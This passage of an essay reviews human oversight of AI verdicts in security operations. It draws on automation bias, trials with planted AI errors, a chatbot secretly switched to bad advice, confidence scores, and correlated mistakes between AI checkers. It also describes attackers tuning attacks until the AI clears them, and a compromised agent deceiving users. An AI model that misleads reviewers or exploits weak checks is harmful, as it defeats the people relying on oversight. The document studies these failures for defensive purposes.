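In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) sets out a philosophical version called AI preemptionism. According to this view, if an authority reliably outperforms someone, that person's best route to the truth is to replace their own reasons with the authority's. This is close to how psychologists define automation bias, except that preemptionism recommends it.

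A reviewer who accepts every recommendation catches no errors, which is a problem for anyone who relies on human approval. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), defines effective oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, and automatic acceptance has no such effect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that organisations adopt AI to overcome human failings and then appoint the same humans to oversee it.

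So a reviewer can act rationally and still be useless as a safeguard. Overriding verdicts occasionally to look diligent would be worse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. But if the machine is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer who overrides 5% of its verdicts at random would pass that test while nearly doubling the errors. The paper also proposes planting known faults and counting how many the reviewer finds. This measures the catch rate directly and is a better test, provided someone also counts the correct verdicts the reviewer overrides.

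Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts and found that they preferred tasks to be done entirely by humans or fully automated, rather than partly automated.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. The court reviewers were less accurate than their assistant overall but still improved on it, because they could recognise many of its mistakes. Similarly, an IT employee may know far less about attacks than an AI system does but know that the backup server was switched off last night. That employee should override the system's claim that last night's transfer was a backup. Deference is therefore a reasonable default only when the reviewer has no specific evidence, which may be true of most cases a non-expert reviews.

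Even there, the argument rests on four assumptions that do not hold in security work: all errors matter equally, the AI's error rate is fixed, each organisation can be considered separately, and the reviewer can only accept or reject a recommendation.

### Unequal costs

A tool that labels every alert harmless misses every attack. Yet if one alert in 10,000 is linked to an attack, then by the inequality a reviewer would reduce the number of errors only if their catch rate were more than 9,999 times their false override rate. Counting errors is the wrong test when one kind of error does far more harm than the other.

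Suppose the AI recommends closing 1,000 alerts and one of them is a real attack. A missed threat costs $25,000, and investigating a harmless alert costs $50. A reviewer who catches 30% of the AI's wrong closures and overrides 10% of its correct ones saves $7,500 on average and wastes about $5,000 on harmless alerts. Review raises the number of errors from one to about 100, but the organisation is still better off. In general, reviewing closures pays if *ed* times the cost of a missed threat exceeds (1 − *e*)*f* times the cost of a false alarm, where *e* is the share of closures that are wrong, *d* is the reviewer's catch rate and *f* is the false override rate.

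The risks of approving and refusing are reversed when the AI recommends isolating a machine. Approving a wrong recommendation interrupts someone's work, while refusing a correct one leaves an attacker in place. A reviewer should usually want better grounds for refusing an isolation than for refusing a closure, unless isolating the machine would interrupt something critical, such as a payroll run.

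Unequal costs are a weaker reason for human review when the reviewer cannot tell correct closures from incorrect ones. If missed threats are expensive enough, that reviewer should send every closure for investigation. Otherwise, they should accept every closure. Overriding a random selection is never the cheapest policy. The costs are also uncertain enough to change whether the reviewer's overrides save money overall. If a missed threat costs $5,000 instead of $25,000, the reviewer in the example saves $1,500 and still wastes about $5,000. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* treats missed threats as unacceptable, which taken literally would mean investigating everything. In their companion paper, *Humans and Automation*, Tilbury and Flowerday criticize tools that try to catch every threat, because those tools produce too many alerts.

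### Attackers and shared mistakes

An AI system's error rate is an average over past cases, but attackers don't choose their methods at random. An attacker who can buy the same product can keep adjusting an attack until the product labels it harmless. The product may still be right 99.9% of the time overall, but its error rate for that attack is close to 100%. An attacker who knows that the reviewer accepts every recommendation only has to fool the AI.

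A reviewer adds protection if they look at something the attacker did not prepare for, such as the backup software's log rather than the AI's explanation.

Mistakes can also repeat across organisations. If 1,000 firms use the same AI system and it wrongly recommends a patch to all of them, all 1,000 will install it if they always accept the AI's recommendations. Suppose instead that each firm's reviewer rejects 10% of bad recommendations (the catch rate) and 5% of good ones (the false override rate). If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, each firm would make fewer errors by accepting everything. But about 100 firms would reject the bad patch, compared with about 50 for a good one, and chance would usually change those totals by fewer than 20. A vendor that counted the rejections could easily spot the bad patch.

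Each firm that defers to the AI avoids some false overrides but deprives other firms of a warning. The value of these warnings depends on whether reviewers judge independently, somebody collects their decisions, and the recommendations are comparable across firms. Recommendations to patch widely used software are comparable, but recommendations to close an alert about one firm's backups probably are not.

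### The option to escalate

So far an override has meant reversing the AI's verdict. A reviewer can also escalate, and this changes the arithmetic more than anything else.

If an AI system gets 50 of 1,000 verdicts wrong, a reviewer who doubts half of the wrong verdicts and a tenth of the right ones will doubt 25 wrong verdicts and 95 right ones. Reversing all 120 would correct 25 errors but create 95, raising the total number of errors from 50 to 120. Escalating them to an expert who judges them all correctly would instead lower the total to 25, or to 31 if the expert gets 5% of them wrong. The reviewer's judgement is the same in both cases, but escalating a right verdict uses some of an expert's time, whereas reversing it produces a wrong decision.

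Even a reviewer who can't tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones can reduce errors by escalating some of them to an expert. If they escalate a random tenth, a perfect expert will find about a tenth of the mistakes. The deference argument therefore gives a non-expert good reason not to reverse the AI on a hunch, but no reason to avoid raising the hunch with an expert.

Escalation takes time and money, and an attacker may use the delay. It is worthwhile when the loss it is likely to prevent outweighs the expert's time, so rules for escalating have to reflect both the stakes and the supply of experts. The reviewer also needs someone to ask who knows more than the AI about the point in doubt. The only IT employee in a company of 60 may have to pay a consultant by the hour, or may be able to phone the backup supplier and ask how much data arrived last night.

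## What experiments with security staff have found

Very few researchers have measured both the catch rate and the false override rate of security staff. Microsoft made the best attempt so far, in a test of its own product.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Staff at a large company may report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, most of them harmless, and analysts must find the real attacks among them. Microsoft makes an AI agent that labels each reported email "malicious" or "not malicious" and adds a short explanation. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested the agent with 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft. About a quarter of them had less than a year's experience.

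Each analyst judged 25 emails from a collection of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts had found 11 of the 93 malicious and the other 82 harmless. The analysts could open screenshots of each email, its text, a list of its links and safe versions of its attachments, so they had evidence to check a verdict against. Bono randomly divided the analysts into three groups. A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it had labelled malicious at the front of the queue. The remaining 59 received their emails in that order too, but did not know that an AI had sorted them.

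The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted mistakes. He relabelled ten malicious emails as "not malicious" and five harmless ones as "malicious", and gave each an explanation that suited the false label. For example, a malicious email that impersonated Microsoft 365 received the explanation for a harmless email that really came from Microsoft 365. Every analyst's queue contained one wrongly cleared email and one wrongly flagged email. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were right, which was true of their queues.

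The table compares these analysts with the control group, which never saw a verdict. The control group's results give an idea of how hard the emails were without one.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Judged correctly without AI | Judged correctly by analysts who saw the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Right | 82% | 88% |
| Malicious | Wrong | 83% | 54% |
| Harmless | Right | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless | Wrong | 52% | 46% |

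Wrong all-clears hurt analysts' accuracy most. Analysts who saw them missed 46% of the malicious emails concerned, compared with 17% in the control group. Each analyst judged only one such email, so these rates represent about 26 of 56 analysts and 9 of 52. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 12 to 46 percentage points, so the effect is almost certainly real, but its size is uncertain. Correct all-clears helped. Analysts who saw them called 14% of the harmless emails malicious, compared with 35% in the control group.

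Analysts accepted 54% of the wrong "malicious" verdicts. The control group, which saw no verdicts, made the same mistake 48% of the time, and the difference was not significant. Bono concludes that analysts do not accept these verdicts automatically, and notes that those who saw the verdicts spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did. But the trial included only one wrongly flagged email per analyst, so it might well have missed an increase in mistakes of 15 or 20 percentage points.

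If the difference between the two kinds of mistake is real, it may be because a "malicious" verdict gives an analyst something to look for, such as a suspicious link, and they can notice that it isn't there, whereas an all-clear gives them a reason to stop looking. Something similar seems to happen with breast X-rays. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* that the median share of cancers radiologists found fell from 71% to 39% when an AI wrongly gave the all-clear. Eye tracking showed that the radiologists also gave less visual attention to the cancer cases.

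Other explanations are possible. The phishing analysts knew that all-clears were more reliable than "malicious" verdicts, and they reached the cleared emails later in the session. The group that saw the emails in the same order but without the verdicts could help separate these effects, but Bono's published error rates compare only the other two groups.

The planted mistakes may also have been easier to catch than real ones. Bono planted them on emails that the agent had judged correctly. A real agent presumably errs most on emails that are hard to judge, and people may find many of those emails hard too. The result also depends on ten wrongly cleared emails from one company's inboxes.

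Microsoft's commercial interest also makes this finding harder to interpret, although a vendor has no obvious reason to exaggerate how often its product misleads people. Bono uses the finding to argue that analysts need not review the agent's all-clears, which is how the product already works. He assumes this arrangement in his headline result, that analysts with the agent find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and attributes 83% of the gain to it.

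### When reviewing an all-clear pays

Suppose that 95% of "not malicious" verdicts are right, as Bono told the analysts. Of 1,000 such verdicts, 950 would be right and 50 wrong. Analysts who saw the verdicts caught 54% of the wrong ones and overrode 14% of the right ones, which here would mean 27 threats caught and 133 false alarms. Review would therefore raise the number of errors from 50, all missed threats, to 156, of which 23 would be missed threats and 133 false alarms. The catch rate is 3.9 times the false override rate, but review would lower the number of errors only if it were more than 19 times as high.

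A missed threat is usually worse than a false alarm, so review can still be worthwhile. It is worthwhile if 27 missed threats are worse than 133 false alarms, so one missed threat has to be about five times as bad as one false alarm. This comparison leaves out the time analysts spend on the other 840 emails, where review changes nothing.

A ratio of five to one is easy to reach if a missed email leads to a stolen account and a false alarm takes ten minutes to clear up. It is harder to reach if most missed emails do no damage. This may often be the case with reported emails, because the person who reported the message was already suspicious of it, though colleagues who received it may not have been.

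Bono's scoring system gave analysts four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. Their 27 catches therefore gained 108 points, while their 133 false alarms lost 133. As a group, the analysts would have scored slightly higher by accepting every all-clear without looking. They would also have finished sooner, which counted towards their pay. Accepting the all-clear was thus a sensible strategy for anyone who found nothing clearly wrong with an email, even though it meant missing attacks.

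Hiding the verdict would not necessarily be better. At the control group's rates, analysts would catch 41 or 42 of the 50 threats but raise about 333 false alarms. They would catch 14 or 15 more threats than analysts who saw the verdict, but they would also raise about 200 more false alarms, or roughly 14 extra false alarms for each extra threat caught.

The all-clears seem to have made analysts less ready to call an email malicious, with little effect on their ability to tell malicious emails from harmless ones. *d*′, the measure of that ability in signal detection theory, is 0 for someone who is guessing. It was about 1.3 for the control group and 1.2 for analysts who saw an all-clear.

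The same calculation for "malicious" verdicts is less reassuring than Bono's account of them. If 80% are right, 1,000 such verdicts contain 800 real attacks and 200 false alarms. Analysts who saw the verdicts rejected 46% of the false alarms and 12% of the real attacks. At those rates, they would correct 92 errors and introduce 96, leaving about as many errors as before, but nearly half would now be missed attacks instead of false alarms. The trial is too small to establish that the balance is this poor. The result still matters because users normally review only "malicious" verdicts, since the product closes the emails it clears.

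### AI helps novices most, on average

Most experiments with security staff measure how much AI helps, and few researchers plant errors as Bono did. In 2024, for example, Microsoft ran trials of Security Copilot, an assistant for security and IT staff. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, in which novices and professionals were asked to summarise incidents, explain scripts, write reports and respond to attacks. The follow-up, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024), reports that in the first, the quality of the novices' work rose by 35% and that of the professionals' by 7%.

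In the follow-up, 181 IT administrators diagnosed failed logins and faulty devices. Those with Copilot were 35% more accurate and 30% faster. Less experienced administrators seemed to gain more, but the difference was not statistically significant. These trials are now mainly of historical interest, partly because the models are out of date. They also could not have revealed much over-trust. An LLM scored the written answers in the follow-up by counting how many of the key facts each contained, so an administrator who copied an invented claim alongside the right facts would not have lost accuracy points.

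A more detailed experiment concerns reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its original source code. Analysts use it to study malicious software and find flaws. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, recruited 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts. The novices averaged two years' experience and the experts six. Each person studied two programs and had an AI assistant for one of them, chosen at random. The assistant could summarise a piece of code, suggest names for its parts or look for vulnerabilities. Participants then explained in writing how to get at a secret file. The researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8 and divided the score by the minutes taken to get a rate of understanding.

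With AI, the novices' average rate rose by 98%, to about 0.07 points a minute. This was statistically indistinguishable from the experts' rate, which AI barely changed. The measure divides score by time, so a novice could catch up by working faster or by understanding more.

The AI users were no more likely than the others to misunderstand a program. Of the 96 explanations, 20 contained at least one misunderstanding, ten with AI and ten without. But three people, all AI users, reported a flaw that did not exist. In each case the assistant had suggested the flaw when asked to look for vulnerabilities, and the person spent more than three times as long as average on the relevant code. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that someone trying to understand a program can investigate a wrong suggestion at length and still accept it.

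Individual results also varied widely around the averages. The ten best AI-assisted performers were five novices and five experts, but nine of the ten weakest were novices. AI therefore brought some novices up to expert level and left others far behind. It may not have misled the weakest novices, since novices also do worse than experts without AI.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered more than how often they used it. The ten strongest participants asked about half as many questions about each piece of code as the ten weakest, and nine of the strongest asked all their questions when they first opened the code. People who named more parts of the program by hand also understood it better, whereas names the assistant inserted made no measurable difference. The link between naming by hand and understanding is only a correlation, and people who already understand a program find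 it easier to name its parts. Still, it fits the idea that a summary is a useful starting point but cannot replace working through the code.

*LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025) reports on two focus groups of master's students with security backgrounds. Eleven students worked without AI, and ten could use any LLM they liked. The tasks resembled questions from a standard entry-level certification exam. The groups differed most on a legitimate email, which 88% of the AI group and 18% of the other group correctly judged not to be phishing. As in Bono's trial, AI seems to have reduced false alarms.

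Results were mixed on harder questions, such as matching defences to threats. Students with AI often recommended redundancy (keeping spare systems) against attacks that exploit unknown flaws, where it offers little protection. Pekaric and colleagues interpret such errors as a sign of over-reliance, but they planted no mistakes, so a wrong answer could have come from the model, the student or both. Students who said they were better at recovering from stress did better with AI, but a group of ten is too small to conclude much from.

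These studies support the claim that novices gain more from AI than experts do, but they do not measure whether novices notice fewer of the AI's errors.

### What practitioners report

Thurner and colleagues asked their 25 interviewees to rate five risks of using LLMs in a security operations center: made-up output, bias, accuracy that declines over time, leaks of confidential data and over-reliance. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could lead to missed threats. One security chief described the change as going from chasing false alarms to missing attacks.

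The interviewees named seven causes of overreliance on AI. Analysts who know less about a subject trust suggestions more than senior colleagues do. Over time, constant use weakens people's ability to check for themselves, and growing trust turns into uncritical acceptance. Time pressure makes the AI's answer a tempting shortcut, while burnout and fatigue leave analysts with less energy to question it. LLMs can also give logical explanations for wrong answers. Finally, people feel less accountable for a decision they share with an AI.

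A SOC manager feared that if the tool worked well, people would skip a review because it was easier, then skip it again, until the LLM was making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. This had not happened, but a few interviewees admitted that they don't always verify what an LLM tells them, which is closer to evidence of actual behaviour.

The rest of what the interviewees said is opinion, as Thurner and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers chose the five risks, and their descriptions may have made the risks seem more pressing. The study did not test how often anyone accepted wrong output. The interviewees may well be right about the causes, but the interviews can't show which of the seven matter most, or whether juniors really are more trusting than seniors, as the seniors claim.

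Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, tried to observe trust as it developed by watching people assess a series of alerts in a simulated SOC with the help of an AI tool. Not all of the participants were professional analysts. Some participants accepted the tool's recommendations more and more quickly as the session went on. Others became suspicious after an early mistake and kept overriding the tool even when it was right.

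The experiment is at most weak evidence that trust becomes a habit early. Malamas and Koutras attribute the difference between participants to whether they saw a misleading recommendation early, but they also report that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order and that the tool behaved the same way for everyone. If so, the timing of the mistakes cannot explain why participants differed.

### Laypeople given wrong advice

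Trials with professionals are weak evidence about office managers or owners of small firms. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment, with 15 people who were familiar with Windows but did not work in security. The participants believed they were testing a new chatbot. In the scenario, an employer had sent them a laptop for working from home, along with a chatbot trained to give security advice. They had to choose a password and set up the firewall, antivirus software, disk encryption and automatic screen lock on a working copy of Windows, so the researchers could see what they did as well as what they said.

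Each participant did the five tasks in one of five orders. The chatbot ran on a model trained to give good advice for the first three tasks, then the researchers secretly switched it to a model trained to give bad advice for the last two. The bad advice included using passwords of three or four characters, opening two channels in the firewall, installing several antivirus programs at once, leaving the disk unencrypted and turning the screen lock off.

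Eight of the 15 participants followed all the bad advice they received, and four followed some of it. Many did so without believing it. The researchers used people's ratings, comments and actions to classify their attitude to the chatbot after each task. They recorded distrust in 17 cases of bad advice and trust in 11. Four people rated their trust very low but completed the task anyway. One wrote, "I have no experience with firewall configuration, so I followed the instructions". Another opened the two firewall channels, then said they would not trust a chatbot to help an average person set up a computer securely.

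Warning these participants to be sceptical would not have helped much, because they were sceptical already. They had no better answer and nobody to ask. They also had no internet access, which makes the experiment harsher than most real situations, although the only IT employee in a small firm may be in a similar position late at night.

People were much better at rejecting bad advice on familiar subjects. Five of the six people whose attitudes the researchers classified distrusted the bad advice about the screen lock, and four of five distrusted the bad advice about encryption. Only two of six distrusted the advice to use a second antivirus program, perhaps because it sounds reasonable that a second program would catch what the first one missed. In practice, security programs running at the same time can interfere with each other. One participant who distrusted this advice knew that it contradicted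 the usual guidance.

Participants also judged the chatbot by things they could see. They trusted it less when a button was not where it had described, and were more willing to believe its security advice when its directions were accurate. But accurate directions were not evidence of good advice, because the researchers had trained the bad model to give correct directions too.

Even the good model sometimes gave poor advice. It suggested some people could leave the laptop unlocked for half an hour for convenience, and at least one accepted this despite misgivings. Lit and colleagues noticed some of these errors only when they read the logs later.

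Fifteen people are too few to give a reliable rate. The bad advice always came after three rounds of mostly good advice, and participants may have felt obliged to use a tool that their supposed employer had provided. The experiment also had no group of experts for comparison. Experts would probably have rejected a three-character password, but about half the professional analysts in Bono's trial missed the one attack that the agent had wrongly cleared.

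### Does over-trust grow as expertise falls?

Nobody seems to have tested the practitioners' view in security by planting errors and comparing people with different levels of expertise. Radiologists have run such experiments, and the results mostly support that view.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned breast X-rays to standard risk categories, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten X-rays and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience got 80% to 82% correct. When it was wrong, the inexperienced got 20% correct, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%.

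Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got fewer than half of these cases right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, so the figures do not carry over directly to real systems. The simulated AI was wrong in 30% of cases, and few hospitals would keep using a tool with that error rate.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) found an even larger difference among 20 trainee radiologists. The trainees read written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, and recommended what to do next. Those in their first three years of training chose correctly 77% of the time when the estimate was right and 45% when it was wrong. Those in their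 last two years scored 91% and 89%.

The trainees also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The advanced trainees' median rating was 5 for right estimates and 1 for wrong ones, so they could usually tell which were wrong. The early-stage trainees' ratings differed less, with a median of 4 for right estimates and 3 for wrong ones. Like the laypeople with the chatbot, the early-stage trainees had some doubts but often followed the advice anyway.

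*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports the same pattern in an experiment where nine readers examined brain scans for bulges in blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as clearly unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when an AI had marked a harmless feature as suspicious. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as clearly unremarkable in both conditions.

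To make these results easier to compare with the phishing trial, the table gives catch rates and false override rates for the experiments that report both. In the medical studies, a reader could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose a wrong answer, so the first column counts only mistakes that people corrected. The second column includes ordinary slips as well as deliberate overrides.

| Reviewers | Right when the AI was wrong | Wrong when the AI was right | Ratio |
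|---|---|---|---|
| Bono: analysts, "not malicious" verdicts | 54% | 14% | 3.9 |
| Bono: analysts, "malicious" verdicts | 46% | 12% | 3.8 |
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 20% | 20% | 1.0 |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 25% | 19% | 1.3 |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 46% | 18% | 2.6 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage | 45% | 23% | 2.0 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced | 89% | 9% | 9.6 |

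The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment had a ratio of 1, so their review did no more good than overriding suggestions at random. These rates imply that they were right about 62% of the time on the 40 X-rays, 12 of which came with wrong suggestions. Accepting every suggestion would have made them right 70% of the time. The very experienced radiologists were right about 71% of the time, making them the only group whose review improved on the suggestions, though only slightly.

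The advanced trainees did far better, but their ratio of 9.6 is still well below the 19 needed for review to reduce errors when an AI is right 95% of the time.

Two results seem to contradict the view that over-trust grows as expertise falls. In the phishing trial, analysts with less than a year's experience found 8 or 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than their more experienced colleagues did. Bono thinks this is because junior analysts spend more of their working day on reported emails. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Are You Sure?* that domain professionals noticed deception by a compromised AI agent less often than general users did (6.8% compared with 9.6%), though a gap this small could be due to chance.

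The phishing result is weaker than it looks because Bono does not report how often analysts at each level missed the planted errors. Analysts could find more attacks and still accept wrong verdicts. The junior analysts may also have been more willing to call any email malicious, which would find more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

Bono's explanation would still fit much of the other evidence. If practice at a particular judgement protects people, a junior analyst who sorts reported emails every day could be harder to mislead about them than a senior colleague who rarely does. The advanced trainees had all completed a placement in breast imaging, so they had more practice at the task as well as more years of training. The laypeople resisted bad advice about screen locks, which they used every day, more often than bad advice about antivirus software. On this view, an organisation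 should choose reviewers by their record on the kind of decision they will review.

Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment in which senior and junior analysts assess alerts under time pressure, with and without an LLM. This would help to settle the question, but to be useful for non-expert reviewers, the experiment would also have to include IT generalists and small-business owners. Some planted errors should concern technical facts and others local facts, such as the backup schedule.

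## Evidence that a non-expert can use: explanations, confidence scores, second models, tests and proofs

Many of the laypeople who followed a chatbot's bad security advice doubted it, but they had nothing to check it against. Vendors now supply evidence that might help, including written explanations, confidence scores, a second AI model's opinion, and the results of tests and proofs. Each helps a reviewer only if it would probably look different to them when the recommendation is wrong. For example, an analyst might spot a mistake in a quoted command that an office manager can't read.

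### Explanations

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps someone verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI system reports only that the maze has a way out, a person must solve the maze or trust the answer. If the system also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a route.

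The drawn route can answer only some questions. If the line crosses a wall, that route fails, but another might exist. To tell which of three exits is nearest, the person would need to see the shortest route to each. Security advice has similar limits. A reviewer can confirm that a backup ran from one line of a log, but can't rule out theft that way.

Most explanations that researchers have tested are less useful than a drawn route. They highlight the words or factors that most influenced the AI's answer, which does little to show whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed checking, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score produced such a gain without any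 explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were published.

An explanation can be useful without describing how the AI reached its answer. Suppose an assistant guesses from the hour that a transfer is a backup, then looks up the backup job and cites it as the reason. That misrepresents its reasoning but gives the reviewer something to check. The reviewer still needs some knowledge, since even a path through a maze can be checked only by someone who knows that walls block the way. Fok and Weld cite research on group problem-solving in which a correct solution persuades people only if those who could not have found it know enough to recognise it. Many non-expert reviewers don't know enough to recognise whether a technical claim is correct, though they may for claims about their own backups.

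Checking also takes effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people weigh that effort against the benefit of being right. They ran five studies with 731 people recruited online, mostly using a simulated AI that chose one of a maze's four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and this route went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

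On small and medium mazes, the drawn route did not measurably change how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes (50 squares by 50), it reduced this over-reliance. Directions in words ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation, although they described the same route. Paying people 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer also reduced over-reliance. In a small follow-up, the drawn route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

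That last result is less encouraging than it looks, because the software had to detect the mistake before it could change the colour. A security product that could do that reliably could withhold the bad advice instead. The mazes also test whether people bother to check, since anyone can recognise a wall, whereas a non-expert reviewer may be willing to check but unable to.

Later work fits this account, although nobody seems to have repeated the maze experiments with security staff. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources, unlike explanations, made people less likely to rely on an LLM's wrong answers. They also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies, which a reader can sometimes notice without knowing the subject. *Justified or Just Convincing* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people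 agree with an AI more often whether or not it was right.

Making checks easier may not be enough if colleagues don't check either. In a computer simulation described in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), easier checking did not help by itself, because the simulated users still followed others who skipped it. Making checks visible to everyone did help. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they still need to be tested with real teams.

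Long explanations take work to interpret. University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes 32 interviews that Raghvendra Singh, a doctoral student, conducted with security professionals. AI tools had reduced the number of alerts they saw, but each remaining case came with explanations, confidence scores and trails of evidence to interpret. Singh calls this work "explanation load". The interviews do not measure whether total work rose or fell. But if people skip checks that take too much effort, as the maze experiments suggest, adding evidence could increase over-trust.

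Singh's interviewees also wanted decisions they could defend to auditors and lawyers. A long explanation may serve that purpose even if nobody checks it. A reviewer deciding whether a transfer was a backup would be helped more by one line with the job's name, start time and size, which they can compare with the backup software.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score is an AI system's estimate of how likely it is to be right. For example, Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for finding flaws in a company's code, has the model challenge each finding and then attaches a score, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Vulnerability Scanner in Enterprise Beta* (2026).

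Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the system is right. For example, 90% of the recommendations with a score of 90% should be right. In general, P(right | score = *s*) = *s*.

Suppose a tool recommends closing 1,000 alerts, giving 800 of the closures a confidence score of 99% and the other 200 a score of 80%. If the scores are calibrated, 8 of the 800 and 40 of the 200 are wrong. A reviewer with no security knowledge can escalate only the 200 and still send 40 of the 48 mistakes to an expert. If the tool had given every closure a score of 95.2%, the scores would still be calibrated, because 952 of the 1,000 are right, but they would not help the reviewer choose which alerts to escalate.

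Confidence scores are calibrated on a particular mix of cases, and a new kind of attack changes the mix. Suppose thieves find a way to copy files that closely resembles a backup. Their thefts raise ten more alerts, and the tool recommends closing all ten with a score of 99%. There are now 810 closures with that score, of which 792, or 97.8%, are right. Overall accuracy has barely changed, but the tool is wrong about every alert from the new attack. An auditor who investigated 100 of the 810 closures would expect to find about two mistakes instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

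A reviewer also cannot assume that the confidence scores were calibrated to begin with. Wrongly closed alerts rarely come to light on their own, so someone has to investigate a random sample of closed alerts to find out how many were attacks. Even if a vendor has done this across all its customers, its scores may be too high for a customer with unusual systems.

Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to search open-source software for flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that outside firms reviewed 1,900 of the 23,019 suspected flaws and confirmed 90.8% of those they reviewed. The 1,900 were probably not a random sample, so the figure may not hold for the other 21,119.

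The model also rated how severe the flaws were. Outsiders reassessed 27 of its ratings and found 14 wrong, 13 of them too high. Only one of the eight flaws it rated critical kept that rating. It gave the top rating to a flaw in Temporal Server, but the program's maintainers rated the flaw low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. The model had the source code, which shows little about how people set up and protect the program. Confidence is different from severity, but a confidence score can be wrong for the same reason.

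### A second model as checker

If the reviewer can't check a recommendation, perhaps another AI model can. Suppose two models each give the wrong verdict on 5% of alerts. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on only 0.25% of alerts (5% of 5%). If they make exactly the same mistakes, both are wrong on 5%, and the second model catches none of the first model's mistakes.

| Share of the first model's mistakes that the second repeats | Both wrong, per 1,000 alerts | Models disagree, per 1,000 alerts | Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong |
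|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 2.5 | 95 | 0.3% |
| 20% | 10 | 80 | 1.1% |
| 40% | 20 | 60 | 2.1% |
| 100% | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |

When two models disagree, a non-expert can't tell which is right but has good reason to escalate the alert to an expert. Suppose each model misjudges 50 of 1,000 alerts, and the second repeats 40% of the first one's mistakes. They would disagree on 60 alerts, and an expert who reviewed only those would find 30 of the first model's 50 mistakes. Agreement is less informative. With this much overlap, it lowers the chance that a verdict is wrong from 5% to about 2%, compared with 0.3% if the models' mistakes were independent.

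*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

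The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. It can't be used in the first column of the table, which depends on how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. Two models that both answer a yes-or-no question wrongly always give the same answer. The study is good evidence that models share causes of error, but it doesn't establish how much their mistakes overlap on security alerts.

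Two models in the study, one from Google and one from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of all the questions, and they chose the same wrong answer in nearly all of those cases. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A buyer who used one to check the other would have gained little from the second model. These models are now old, and current ones make fewer mistakes, but if the trend has continued, they share more of the mistakes that remain.

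When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated less accurate models, particularly those from the same company, because it marked mistakes it shared with them as correct. A model that challenges its own findings, as Claude Security's does, may catch careless errors but is less able to catch mistakes it makes consistently.

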